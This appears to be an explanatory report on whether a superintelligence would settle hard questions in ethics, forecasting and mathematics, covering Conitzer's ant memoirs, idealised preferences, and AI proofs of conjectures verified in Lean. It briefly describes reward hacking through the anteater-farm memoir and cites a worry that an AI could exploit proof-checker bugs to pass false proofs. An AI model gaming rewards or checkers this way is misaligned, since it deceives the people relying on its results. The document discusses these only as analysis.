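# Would a superintelligence find hard questions easy? Greater intelligence and the limits of predicting the future

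## What makes a question hard, and what would settle it

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave a similar early definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and left open whether such a mind would run on a computer or on living tissue. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, instead define it as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Writers who take the prospect seriously disagree about how much such a mind would help with the questions in policy, strategy and ethics that people argue over endlessly.

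One side expects superior intelligence to settle many hard questions. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would answer ethical questions more accurately than people do, "in so far as they have correct answers", and would be better at working out which policies lead to which results. Someone unsure how to judge an outcome could ask the machine how they would judge it after thinking for a very long time, with a better memory. The researcher Carl Shulman made a related case for AI advisers in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes a common view that everything depends on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. On that view, once AI is aligned, people can use it to solve the remaining problems.

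The other side starts from the limits of prediction. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) respond to the French mathematician Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and for which nothing would be uncertain. They reply that some tasks, including some kinds of forecasting, have a "low ceiling", meaning that even unlimited thinking power brings little skill at them. The sceptical conclusion about debate needs a further premise, that the best course of action depends on how things turn out in the long run. If no mind can foresee that, then minds far beyond ours would go on arguing about what to do.

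Part of the disagreement comes from a loose use of "settle". Here, a question is open and shut for a given mind if that mind can answer it with modest effort and with high, justified confidence. For example, 17 times 24 is open and shut for an adult with a pencil but not for a toddler. The confidence must be justified because many people are already certain about immigration, and their certainty hasn't settled it. Outperforming humans is a much weaker achievement. A forecaster who calls 60% of close elections correctly when rivals manage 55% has outperformed them but hasn't settled who will win the next one.

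Bostrom makes the weaker kind of claim about policy, and Genewein and colleagues, who think AI progress may well accelerate, still write that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. So the two sides are closer than they look. The remaining question is which disputes would become easy to settle, and that depends on what makes each one hard.

### Five sources of difficulty

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking of any task how much being smarter helps, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. His example is an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), a personal essay on the questions that would defeat a superintelligence, sorts them by what is missing: insight, resources, data, agreed preferences or a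 shortcut through a long computation. This report drops resources as a separate category, because they affect all the others, and adds the reactions of other people, which makes five sources of difficulty.

Some questions are hard only because the reasoning is long, and once somebody has found it, others can check it. A difficult sudoku may take an evening to solve but only a minute to check. Extra intelligence helps a lot with such questions because the work lies in finding the answer's structure. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which is otherwise sceptical of an all-powerful superintelligence, accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at theorem proving, coding and chess. If only the superintelligence could follow its argument, the rest of us would have to trust it even though it had settled the question for itself.

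Other questions are hard because nobody can measure the facts that would answer them. No historian can now find out how many people stood in a village square on a given morning in 1750, because nobody counted. Amodei's example is particle physics, where ingenious people have produced a wide range of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) study a version of the problem that more data of the same sort cannot fix. Suppose that two thirds of households answer a survey, roughly the response rate of the main US employment survey in July 2025, and that 60% of those report a rise in income. The true share could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the households that didn't answer had a rise, to 73%, if all of them did. Doubling the sample at the same response rate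 would not narrow that range.

A different kind of data, such as administrative records on the households that didn't respond, can narrow the range. So can an assumption about those households, but the stronger the assumption, the less credible the conclusion, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. No dataset records what would have happened otherwise, such as how a patient who took drug A would have fared on drug B. Randomised trials help with averages over many patients, but in real trials people drop out or don't take what the doctors assigned them. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that present machine-learning systems handle such gaps better than people do. Their judgment applies to current designs, whereas the arithmetic of the survey limits any intelligence. Amodei's answer to the general worry is that intelligence can get more data, for instance by speeding up the construction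 of a bigger accelerator. This is a good answer for particle physics, but it doesn't help with the village square.

A third difficulty is that the computation may have no shortcut. Players of the children's card game War make no decisions after the deal, yet the practical way to learn who wins is to play the game out. *The Structure of Opacity* compares a law of physics to a program and the future to its output, so a mind could know the program perfectly and still have to run it. The essay's best evidence comes from chess, where people wrote all the rules. A table giving the true value of every position exists in principle but is astronomically large. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network on the evaluations of a leading chess program, then made it play without looking ahead. It reached a blitz rating near 2900, which is grandmaster level, but was still weaker than the program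 it had learned from, which does look ahead.

Nobody has proved that chess lacks a compact formula, and the same goes for most natural systems. "No shortcut" usually means that people have looked and failed, which is weaker evidence against a superintelligence than against us. Among recent AI results Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain search problems take a time that grows exponentially with their size. Experts had widely assumed that no fast method existed there. (In chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, the obstacle is mostly one of measurement.)

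Some questions are hard because the outcome depends on how other minds react. If the radio reports that a side road is clear, drivers who heard the report may fill it. A market forecast can likewise move the market, whereas a weather forecast, as *The Structure of Opacity* puts it, "does not negotiate with the cloud." Sometimes a forecaster can find a figure that stays right after everyone has heard it, and a more intelligent forecaster would do so more often. Opponents are a harder problem, because they benefit from making the forecast wrong and may have intelligent machines too. The essay *The hard problems for superintelligence* reports an exchange on whether a superintelligence could have changed the result of the 2024 US presidential election. The podcast host Liron Shapira thought it obviously could. The essay argues that this is less certain, because of cunning humans, unexpected events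 and the inertia of crowds.

Finally, a question may turn on values or have no determinate answer. Two sisters can agree on every fact about their late mother's house and still disagree about whether to sell it. A shared value might settle the question, or a procedure that both accept, such as a vote or a bargain. A superintelligence could lay out the trade-offs and propose procedures. Whether it could do more depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, observes that if moral realism is true, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to work out what is right. Other questions have no determinate answer because they are vague, such as how many grains of sand make a heap, and no discovery would settle them.

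A task can be hard even when the question behind it is easy to answer. *The hard problems for superintelligence* lists changing habits among the problems that more intelligence barely helps with, because information alone does not make people exercise or quit smoking. That is true, but whether quitting would make a smoker healthier is about as settled as medical questions get. A superintelligence might settle many arguments without changing much.

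### Degrees of belief and expected value

A mind that cannot be certain of an answer can still have the right amount of confidence in it. Probability here means a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly someone with particular evidence expects something to be true. Updating means revising that number as evidence comes in. The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible results, each weighted by its probability.

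A drawer holds two coins that look alike. One is fair and the other lands heads 80% of the time. Someone takes a coin at random, so her degree of belief that she holds the biased one is 0.5. She tosses it three times and gets three heads. The biased coin would do that with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, the fair coin with probability 0.125. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating, multiplies each starting probability by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the evidence, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

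0.5 × 0.512 / (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.125) ≈ 0.80

Her probability of heads on the next toss is therefore 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.74. If a friend offers her an even bet of $10, betting on heads has an expected value of 0.74 × $10 − 0.26 × $10 = $4.80, and betting on tails loses the same amount on average.

### Predicting an outcome and choosing well

It is easy to see that she should bet on heads, even though the outcome of the next toss is uncertain. A superintelligence with the same evidence would also give heads a probability of 0.74 and make the same bet. It could do better only with other evidence, such as video of the spin.

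This happens because choosing between options only requires comparing them. Nobody can predict whether a given car journey will end in a crash, but wearing a seat belt is still the better option, and anything that affects belted and unbelted drivers equally doesn't change the comparison. Some parts of an outcome are also easier to predict than others. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a match against the chess program Stockfish, where a human opponent can easily predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

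A question can also stay hard when nobody disputes the forecast. Suppose everyone in a town agrees on exactly what a new road will do: it will save 20,000 commuters ten minutes a day and destroy forty homes. They can still argue for years about whether to build it.

The sceptical argument therefore works only if the long run is more than unforeseeable. The unforeseeable consequences must also not cancel out when the options are compared, and they must be large enough to overturn the ranking based on foreseeable consequences. This is plainly false for seat belts but at least arguable for an act whose effects spread over centuries, and much of the serious disagreement is about such acts.

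A choice can also stay open because the decision maker has no justified probabilities. In the framework that Dominitz and Manski use, a decision maker lists the possible states of the world and the value of each action in each state. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Discarding dominated actions requires no probabilities, and almost every theorist accepts this step. Choosing among the remaining actions is harder. A farmer might have to choose between a crop that thrives in dry years and one that thrives in wet years. If she has a well-founded probability of a dry year, she can rank the crops by expected value. Without one, she may cautiously plant the crop with the better worst year while her neighbour plants the one with the better best year, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician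 Thomas Ferguson, who called situations with a single best decision rule "rare and uninteresting". More intelligence helps the farmer if it yields a better probability, but it is hard to see how it would help if the evidence cannot support one.

### The eight cases

Most public disputes mix several of the five difficulties. An argument about closing schools in an epidemic involves facts that nobody recorded, parents who change their behaviour when they hear the news, and a judgement about how to weigh a term's schooling against a risk to grandparents. If a superintelligence failed to settle that argument, it would be hard to tell which difficulty was responsible. Each case in the table is hard mainly for one or two reasons, so a reader can see which difficulties intelligence can overcome. The sorting of cases is provisional because, as *The Structure of Opacity* points out, people often learn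 that a problem had no shortcut only by searching for one and failing.

| Case | Question | Main source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ants and humans | What should far superior minds do on behalf of simpler ones? | Values, or no determinate answer |
| Mathematical conjectures | Is the statement true? | Long but checkable reasoning |
| COVID-19 | Which policies would have worked best? | Facts nobody can measure; minds that react |
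| Pinball and the weather | Where will the ball, or the storm, be later? | Facts nobody can measure finely enough; no shortcut |
| Politics and economics | What will happen in months, years or decades? | Minds that react; facts nobody can measure |
| Giving to charity | Which gift does more good in the long run? | Facts nobody can measure |
| Population ethics | Is a larger population better, other things equal? | Values, or no determinate answer |
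| Handing major decisions to AI | Should people do it, and when? | Minds that react; values |

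## Ants and humans: would far superior minds still disagree about what to do?

People who write about superintelligence sometimes say that it would be to us as we are to ants. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses this comparison to argue that a superintelligence would have options no human has dreamed of. A human author can't give examples of such options, so he imagines that ants have got humans to work for them and writes short memoirs by those humans. In the last memoir, the humans know incomparably more than the ants and still disagree about what to do for them. His chapter appears in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli.

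Conitzer requires the humans to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. He assumes the ants can make the humans obey, since he cares about whether each arrangement would be desirable, not whether it is feasible. He also rules out upgrading the ants' brains.

### The seven memoirs

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and spear any anteater that comes near. They never study disease, because none of their tasks requires it. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do and carry on with their jobs while colonies collapse.

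The humans in the second memoir have more freedom and a badly chosen reward. They get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters close to a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ants. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans spear it. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that its designers didn't intend. Conitzer adds that the ants could never have foreseen the farms, and that nobody could explain them to the ants afterwards.

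The next three memoirs restrict the humans in different ways, and in each of them a fungus kills the ants. In the third, humans study nature in their spare time and identify the fungus, but they still do only their old jobs for the ants. In the fourth, they may only pass on information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infection. In the fifth, they may act on their own theories, but only in ways ants would recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the nest. They may not use an antifungal drug, because it is too far beyond anything ants understand.

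In the sixth memoir, humans may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, above all the ant hill. The humans cover Mars with laboratories, guard against new diseases and meteorites, and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun ages. The ants stay at home and never learn that other planets exist. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to settle some of those planets, even if their hills had to be slightly modified.

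The narrator of the seventh memoir is an engineer who builds spaceships that carry ants at close to the speed of light. Time passes more slowly on board, so the ants can watch other colonies develop at high speed. The engineer does this because a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decided that ants would probably want it if they understood what humans understand. The decision was controversial within the Council. Its members gave up asking the ants long ago, and they now have many rival theories about how to interpret ant behaviour and the little communication that gets through.

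### What Conitzer says about the Council's question

Conitzer writes that it may not be "even meaningful" for the Council to ask what the ants would want, because to comprehend such options "the ants would have to be different from what they are." The Council could instead follow a simple rule, such as maximising the ants' total pleasure minus their pain. But it would then be acting mostly on its own view of what is good for ants, when it was supposed to follow theirs.

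He never says whether a mind far above the human level would find the question easy. He comes closest with his earlier remark that such a mind would have an advantage over us if moral realism is true. He also considers an AI that is vastly cleverer than people but has no access to what being human is like, much as a colour scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red. This AI would need information from us that more cleverness might not replace.

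In the chapter's conclusion, Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require resolving every well-posed problem in philosophy. He adapts the term from "NP-complete", which computer scientists use for problems that are among the hardest in a large class of search problems. When researchers learn that a problem is NP-complete, they usually stop looking for a fast method that always works and settle for good approximations. He thinks people might do something similar with alignment, with help from AI and a long period of reflection. His argument is about how hard it is for humans to say what they want from a superintelligence, not how hard a superintelligence would find philosophy.

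Prediction plays almost no part in the argument. The ants fail to anticipate the anteater farms, but the Council can know quite well what the travellers would see, because physicists can calculate that a year on board a ship at 99% of the speed of light corresponds to 1/√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 7.1 years at home. Its members disagree about whether ants would want to see it. The chapter therefore gives little support to the claim that superior minds would keep debating because nobody can foresee the long run.

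### Would a better Council agree?

One objection is that humans are not superintelligent, so their failure to agree tells us little about minds far above ours. The chapter contains good evidence for this objection. Ants could never find out why their colonies were dying, but the humans of the third memoir identified the fungus fairly quickly. An ant that concluded from its own failure that no one could answer the question would have been wrong. The Council's disagreement is also fictional. Conitzer calls the memoirs a literary device and invites readers to correct them, so they can make a disagreement plausible but can't show that one would occur.

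Whether a better Council would agree depends on why this one disagrees. It may lack facts about the future, such as whether ants on fast ships would stop foraging or whether their descendants would die out after a few generations. Better forecasts would then end some of the argument. But members would still disagree even if they could all watch a complete film of both futures, with and without the ships. A member who thinks the search for new ground matters most to ants would still favour the ships, while a colleague who puts attachment to the nest first would still oppose them.

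The Council may also lack facts about ants as they are now, including what, if anything, it is like to be one. The objection is stronger here, because a superintelligence with better instruments might well discover something like ants suffering badly whenever they leave the nest, and most members would then probably change their minds about the ships. Conitzer allows that the ants might somehow go on supplying this kind of information. But it would cover only the feelings and preferences that ants have, and the Council wants to know about a preference they don't have, about something they can't conceive of. If there is no single answer to what the ants would want, extra intelligence can't find one.

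### Idealised preferences

Idealised preferences are what someone would want if they knew more and reasoned better. They are often easy to work out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knew where the diamond was would not simply hand him box A. The idealised Fred knows just one more fact than the real Fred, and he would clearly choose box B.

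Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should start by working out the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind. This is roughly what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The machine would act on those wishes where people's wishes agree and leave options open where they differ.

Yudkowsky saw that the wishes might not agree. In a harder version of the story, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what computer code he would want a safe AI to have. Fred would need years of education to answer, and Yudkowsky expects that versions of Fred whose histories split along the way would probably write different AIs. But today's Fred would not want anyone to build an AI that covers the solar system in paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip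 or a solar system is.

Yudkowsky used three rough measures to describe such cases. Spread is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are. For example, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would reject the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a single theory of morality that everyone would discover. Without one, people would have to reach an answer by making the decision themselves.

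In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) explains why extra knowledge might not remove disagreement about what to do. He imagines a robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in a particular slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot as knowledgeable as they liked and check that the slot hadn't changed. Humans have no such slot. Their desires, habits and principles form a tangle, which idealisation has to turn into something consistent. That requires choices that more facts about the world don't settle, such as how much weight to give a gut reaction against a simple principle, or whether a wish to be a kinder person overrides a present wish for revenge.

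People are undecided about procedures too, so letting the person choose one may not settle the question. Letting the idealised person choose is circular, because somebody must already have picked a procedure to produce that person. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by a vote under the best voting system.

### Two orders of learning

For questions of fact, the order in which evidence arrives shouldn't matter. Take the coin from the previous section, which is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 80% of the time, and suppose three tosses give two heads and a tail. The biased coin gives heads, heads, tails with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and tails, heads, heads with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, which is also 0.128. The fair coin gives each sequence with probability 0.125. The chance that the coin is biased is therefore 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.125) ≈ 0.51 in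 both cases, and anyone whose answer depends on the order has made a mistake.

Values may not work like this. Suppose Nadia inherits a field and must decide whether to keep farming it or let it return to forest. She plans to read two accurate books, one about the families who farmed the valley and one about the wildlife that lived there before them. Her leaning can range from −10 (forest) to +10 (farm) and starts at 0. Each book moves her 4 points towards its side, or only 2 if she already leans the other way, because her existing attachment weakens the effect.

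| Order of reading | Start | After the first book | After the second book | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, then wildlife | 0 | +4 | +2 | Keep the farm |
| Wildlife, then farming | 0 | −4 | −2 | Let the forest return |

Nadia ends up knowing the same things either way, but she reaches opposite decisions. A superintelligence that understood her well could predict both decisions perfectly and tell her about them before she opened a book, but she would still have to decide.

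She might ask it to correct for the order. Averaging the two results gives 0, which means indifference, but neither Nadia is indifferent. She might also deny that there is anything to correct. People who love their home town generally know that they would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and few conclude that their love is an error. In the coin case, there is a fact about which coin she holds, so an order effect would lead some people away from the truth. We could call one of the Nadias mistaken only if there were a similar fact about what she ought to do with the field. Moral realists believe that such facts exist, and others deny it.

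The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strongly people's values would depend on reading order after very long reflection. If each book had moved Nadia by 4 points whatever her leaning, she would have ended at 0 in either order. Carlsmith allows that a wide range of procedures might lead to roughly the same place. He also points out that people can agree on a lot without agreeing on everything. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would devote itself to eating bricks or torturing cats, and presumably no reading order would make Nadia want to turn the field into a toxic waste dump.

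With ants there is much more room for different endpoints. An ant that understood relativity would need a different mind, and there are many ways to build one. One designer might start from the drive to forage and get an ant that longs to travel, while another might start from the drive to guard the nest and get an ant that finds travel horrible. Two members of the Council could then disagree forever, because each would be correctly describing a different ant. Carlsmith finds it strange to give a vastly enhanced ant or dog much authority over what the original animal truly values, and asks what would make humans different.

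A superintelligence could explain many of its options to humans and ask what we think, whereas the Council has given up doing this with ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that people could follow everything important with enough time and help, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. He notes that a century after physicists developed quantum mechanics, we have made little progress towards an intuitive grasp of it.

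### Deferring to a better-informed mind

Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence for our own considered judgement, which is one form of deference. The entry *Principle of epistemic deference*, which cites his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, states the general rule that we should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Patients reason similarly when they trust a good doctor's diagnosis over their own.

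The rule works well for Fred's boxes. If the machine says that the diamond is in box B, and Fred has good reason to think it honest, he should take box B. The rule works less well for Nadia. The machine may correctly believe that she would keep the farm after one course of reading and give it up after the other, but if she defers to that belief, she still has to decide. This is no objection to Bostrom, who limited his claim about ethics to questions that have correct answers, but it does mean that a superintelligence could be right about everything and still leave some questions open.

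Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that is 99% confident that, after ideal reflection, between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposition. By the standard of the previous section, the machine would have settled how people would divide, but not what to do about the fifth or so who would not accept it.

Deferring to an adviser is also harder when the answer makes no sense to the person deferring. Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, can't explain why, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith stipulates that he would agree if he went through the same process as the being. Its view could be a great insight or the result of something like brainwashing. If Carlsmith's values are whatever the right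 process would produce, he has no independent truth to check the result against, so he must first decide which processes to trust.

Yudkowsky would give incomprehensible advice more weight when it is advice against doing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The rule is cautious because wrongly forbidding something usually does less damage than wrongly requiring it.

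Greater intelligence would help the Council with much of its work. Members with far better minds would very probably agree to cure the fungus and close the anteater farms, since ants already behave as though they want to live. They might also agree that the question about spaceships has several defensible answers. They would then have to pick one by a vote or a bargain, because further study wouldn't settle the question. They could keep their options open by sending only a few colonies, but the ants left at home would die long before the Council changed its mind.

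## Mathematical conjectures that AI has proved or refuted

Unlike Conitzer's Council, which had no way to show that one theory of what ants want was right, mathematicians can show that an answer is right by proving it. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. In 2026, AI systems proved or refuted many conjectures that experts had failed to settle for decades. These results are the best evidence that some questions are hard for people mainly because people aren't clever enough.

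Mathematics is a favorable case for the optimistic view for two reasons. No information is missing, because the definitions and axioms (starting assumptions) are in the textbooks, and no survey or experiment could add to them. A proof, like the solution to a sudoku, is also usually far easier to check than to find, although whether finding is harder than checking for a large class of problems is still an open question, known as P versus NP.

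### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. Lean, a computer program that checks proofs, requires every step. A human or AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

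Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, can be far simpler than the mind that found the proof. If a superintelligence writes its argument in Lean, people can know that the theorem is true without following the argument. In mathematics, at least, we would mostly not have to take its conclusions on trust.

The formal statement may still not mean what its author intended, and the kernel may have bugs. For example, Lean gives 2 − 3 = 0 when the author has declared the numbers to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a careless formula can state a different theorem. The computer scientist Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries more about this than about bugs. The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that past kernel bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks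 a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. But when he wrote, on 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn.

### Conjectures that experts believed

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. In its simplest form, it concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number x above 2 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, there would be about 78,630 primes up to a million on average. The true count is 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis states that the error up to any number n never gets much bigger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. Mathematicians proved in 1896 that the error shrinks as a percentage of the count as n grows, but their result still allowed much larger errors than the hypothesis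 does.

Most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis was true, but few expected a proof soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects press reports that he worked on it for months with Claude, the company's AI model, and repeatedly steered the model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. It had no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

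A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles, and that it proves exactly that statement. To rule out a bug in Lean's kernel, they ran several other checkers, some written by third parties in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Rubinstein reports running separate checks of all 175,187 files and finding no errors.

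Aaronson and his colleague Andris Ambainis posed a second conjecture in 2009. The best-known speedups from quantum computers, such as the one for factoring large numbers, rely on a hidden pattern in the input. Aaronson and Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. Most experts thought it couldn't, but they were unable to prove it.

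The two researchers turned this into a question about formulas. The probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a sum of products of the bits in the string. They conjectured that unless such a formula barely varies, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it, however long the string is. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, where each x is 0 or 1. The value lies between 0.1 and 0.9. An ordinary computer that reads only bit 4 can narrow this to between 0.1 and 0.4 if the bit is 0, or between 0.6 and 0.9 if it is 1. If there is always another influential bit to read, the ordinary computer can repeat this step until it has a good estimate of the probability, and on most strings it won't need to read many bits.

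A research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running an Anthropic model that is not public, produced a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, and the proof was verified in Lean. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had blogged in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to contain an error. This time, human experts also went through the proof and understood it. Four of them, who had proved a special case three months earlier, soon wrote an exposition. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the whole conjecture within some more years, so AI may have brought the result forward.

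### Where experts were divided or wrong

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, concerns problems with many constraints. Suppose thousands of party guests must each wear one of a hundred colours, and each rule links two guests so that either one's colour determines the other's. If Ana wears red, Ben must wear green; if she wears blue, he must wear yellow. When the guests can obey every rule, you can easily find a solution by picking a colour for Ana, following the rules from guest to guest, and starting again with another colour if you reach a contradiction. When they can obey at most 99% of the rules, this method fails, because following one rule that should be broken makes every colour derived from it wrong.

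Roughly, the conjecture is that if P and NP differ, as nearly all experts believe, then with enough colours no fast method can always distinguish parties where the guests could obey 99% of the rules from parties where they couldn't obey even 1%. It implies that for many practical optimisation problems, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is as hard as solving NP-complete problems.

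Experts disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that many colleagues of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, doubted it, although she never did. In January 2026, Gasarch still expected to wait ten to twenty years for a proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, at first thought a friend's message about a possible proof on 11 September was a joke.

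The AI company OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, as one of 372 mathematical results. It came with a Lean certificate, but no human seemed to have understood it when Aaronson wrote about it the next day. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper horribly written and nearly impossible to read without AI help. She noted that it introduces a completely new code (a way of encoding information), built using "some crazy recursive construction". The new code is some evidence against the view that AI only recombines what people have already written.

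Another result from early October overturned a working consensus. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to 0, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. In decades of work, researchers had found only savings too small to lower either exponent.

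Researchers therefore began to treat the exponents as facts. The 3SUM and shortest paths hypotheses state that no method can lower these exponents at all. Researchers used the hypotheses as premises to show that many other problems are hard too, through reductions, which are procedures for turning one problem into another. If someone can quickly turn 3SUM into problem B, a fast method for B would also solve 3SUM quickly, so anyone who believes that 3SUM is hard should believe that B is hard as well.

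*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses, lowering the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two authors worked to understand it, then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean. The practical gain is tiny, since n¹·⁹⁹⁹² is only about 1% less than n² for a list of a million numbers. But the hypotheses ruled out any lower exponent, so even a small decrease refutes them. The reductions that had made other problems look hard now turn the new algorithm into faster methods for many of them, including a standard way of comparing RNA structures.

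A new algorithm refuted both hypotheses by solving a problem about triangles in networks faster than they allowed. Many researchers had considered this problem one of the most reliably hard in the field. Solving it amounts to computing a few selected entries in a huge table, and fast methods waste effort by computing the whole table. The new algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, skipping operations that serve only unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other known methods and failed. The main ingredient had been available for over forty years, but people lacked the insight to use it.

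Another example is matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers, where the question was also how the work grows with the size of the table. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the best possible exponent for this growth was 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4.

### What the results say about "no shortcut"

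What happened to the 3SUM hypothesis shows how weak the evidence from failed searches can be. Even many results that supported one another didn't strengthen that evidence, because they all rested on the same failures. A sceptic who says that no mind could answer some question therefore needs a better argument than a long history of failed attempts. The arithmetic of Dominitz and Manski's survey provides one.

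Several of the new results also partly support the sceptics, because in them AI has proved limits that greater intelligence can't overcome. The theorem on matrix multiplication means that no algorithm, however intelligent its author, will get below 9/4. The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem rules out a class of quantum speedups. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can therefore compute a quantity called the permanent.

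The list of successes may overstate AI's ability. OpenAI published hundreds of results, but these don't show how many conjectures its systems tried and failed to settle, and the famous problems AI solved may have happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis weakens this objection because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, people had named it for decades as the problem whose solution would mark a dangerous level of AI. P versus NP remains open, though, and Aaronson now ranks it first among unsolved problems.

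### Questions that the axioms leave open

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved, roughly, that for any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Logicians call these statements independent of the axioms. A more intelligent prover could not settle them from the same axioms, because the theorem limits what follows from the axioms themselves.

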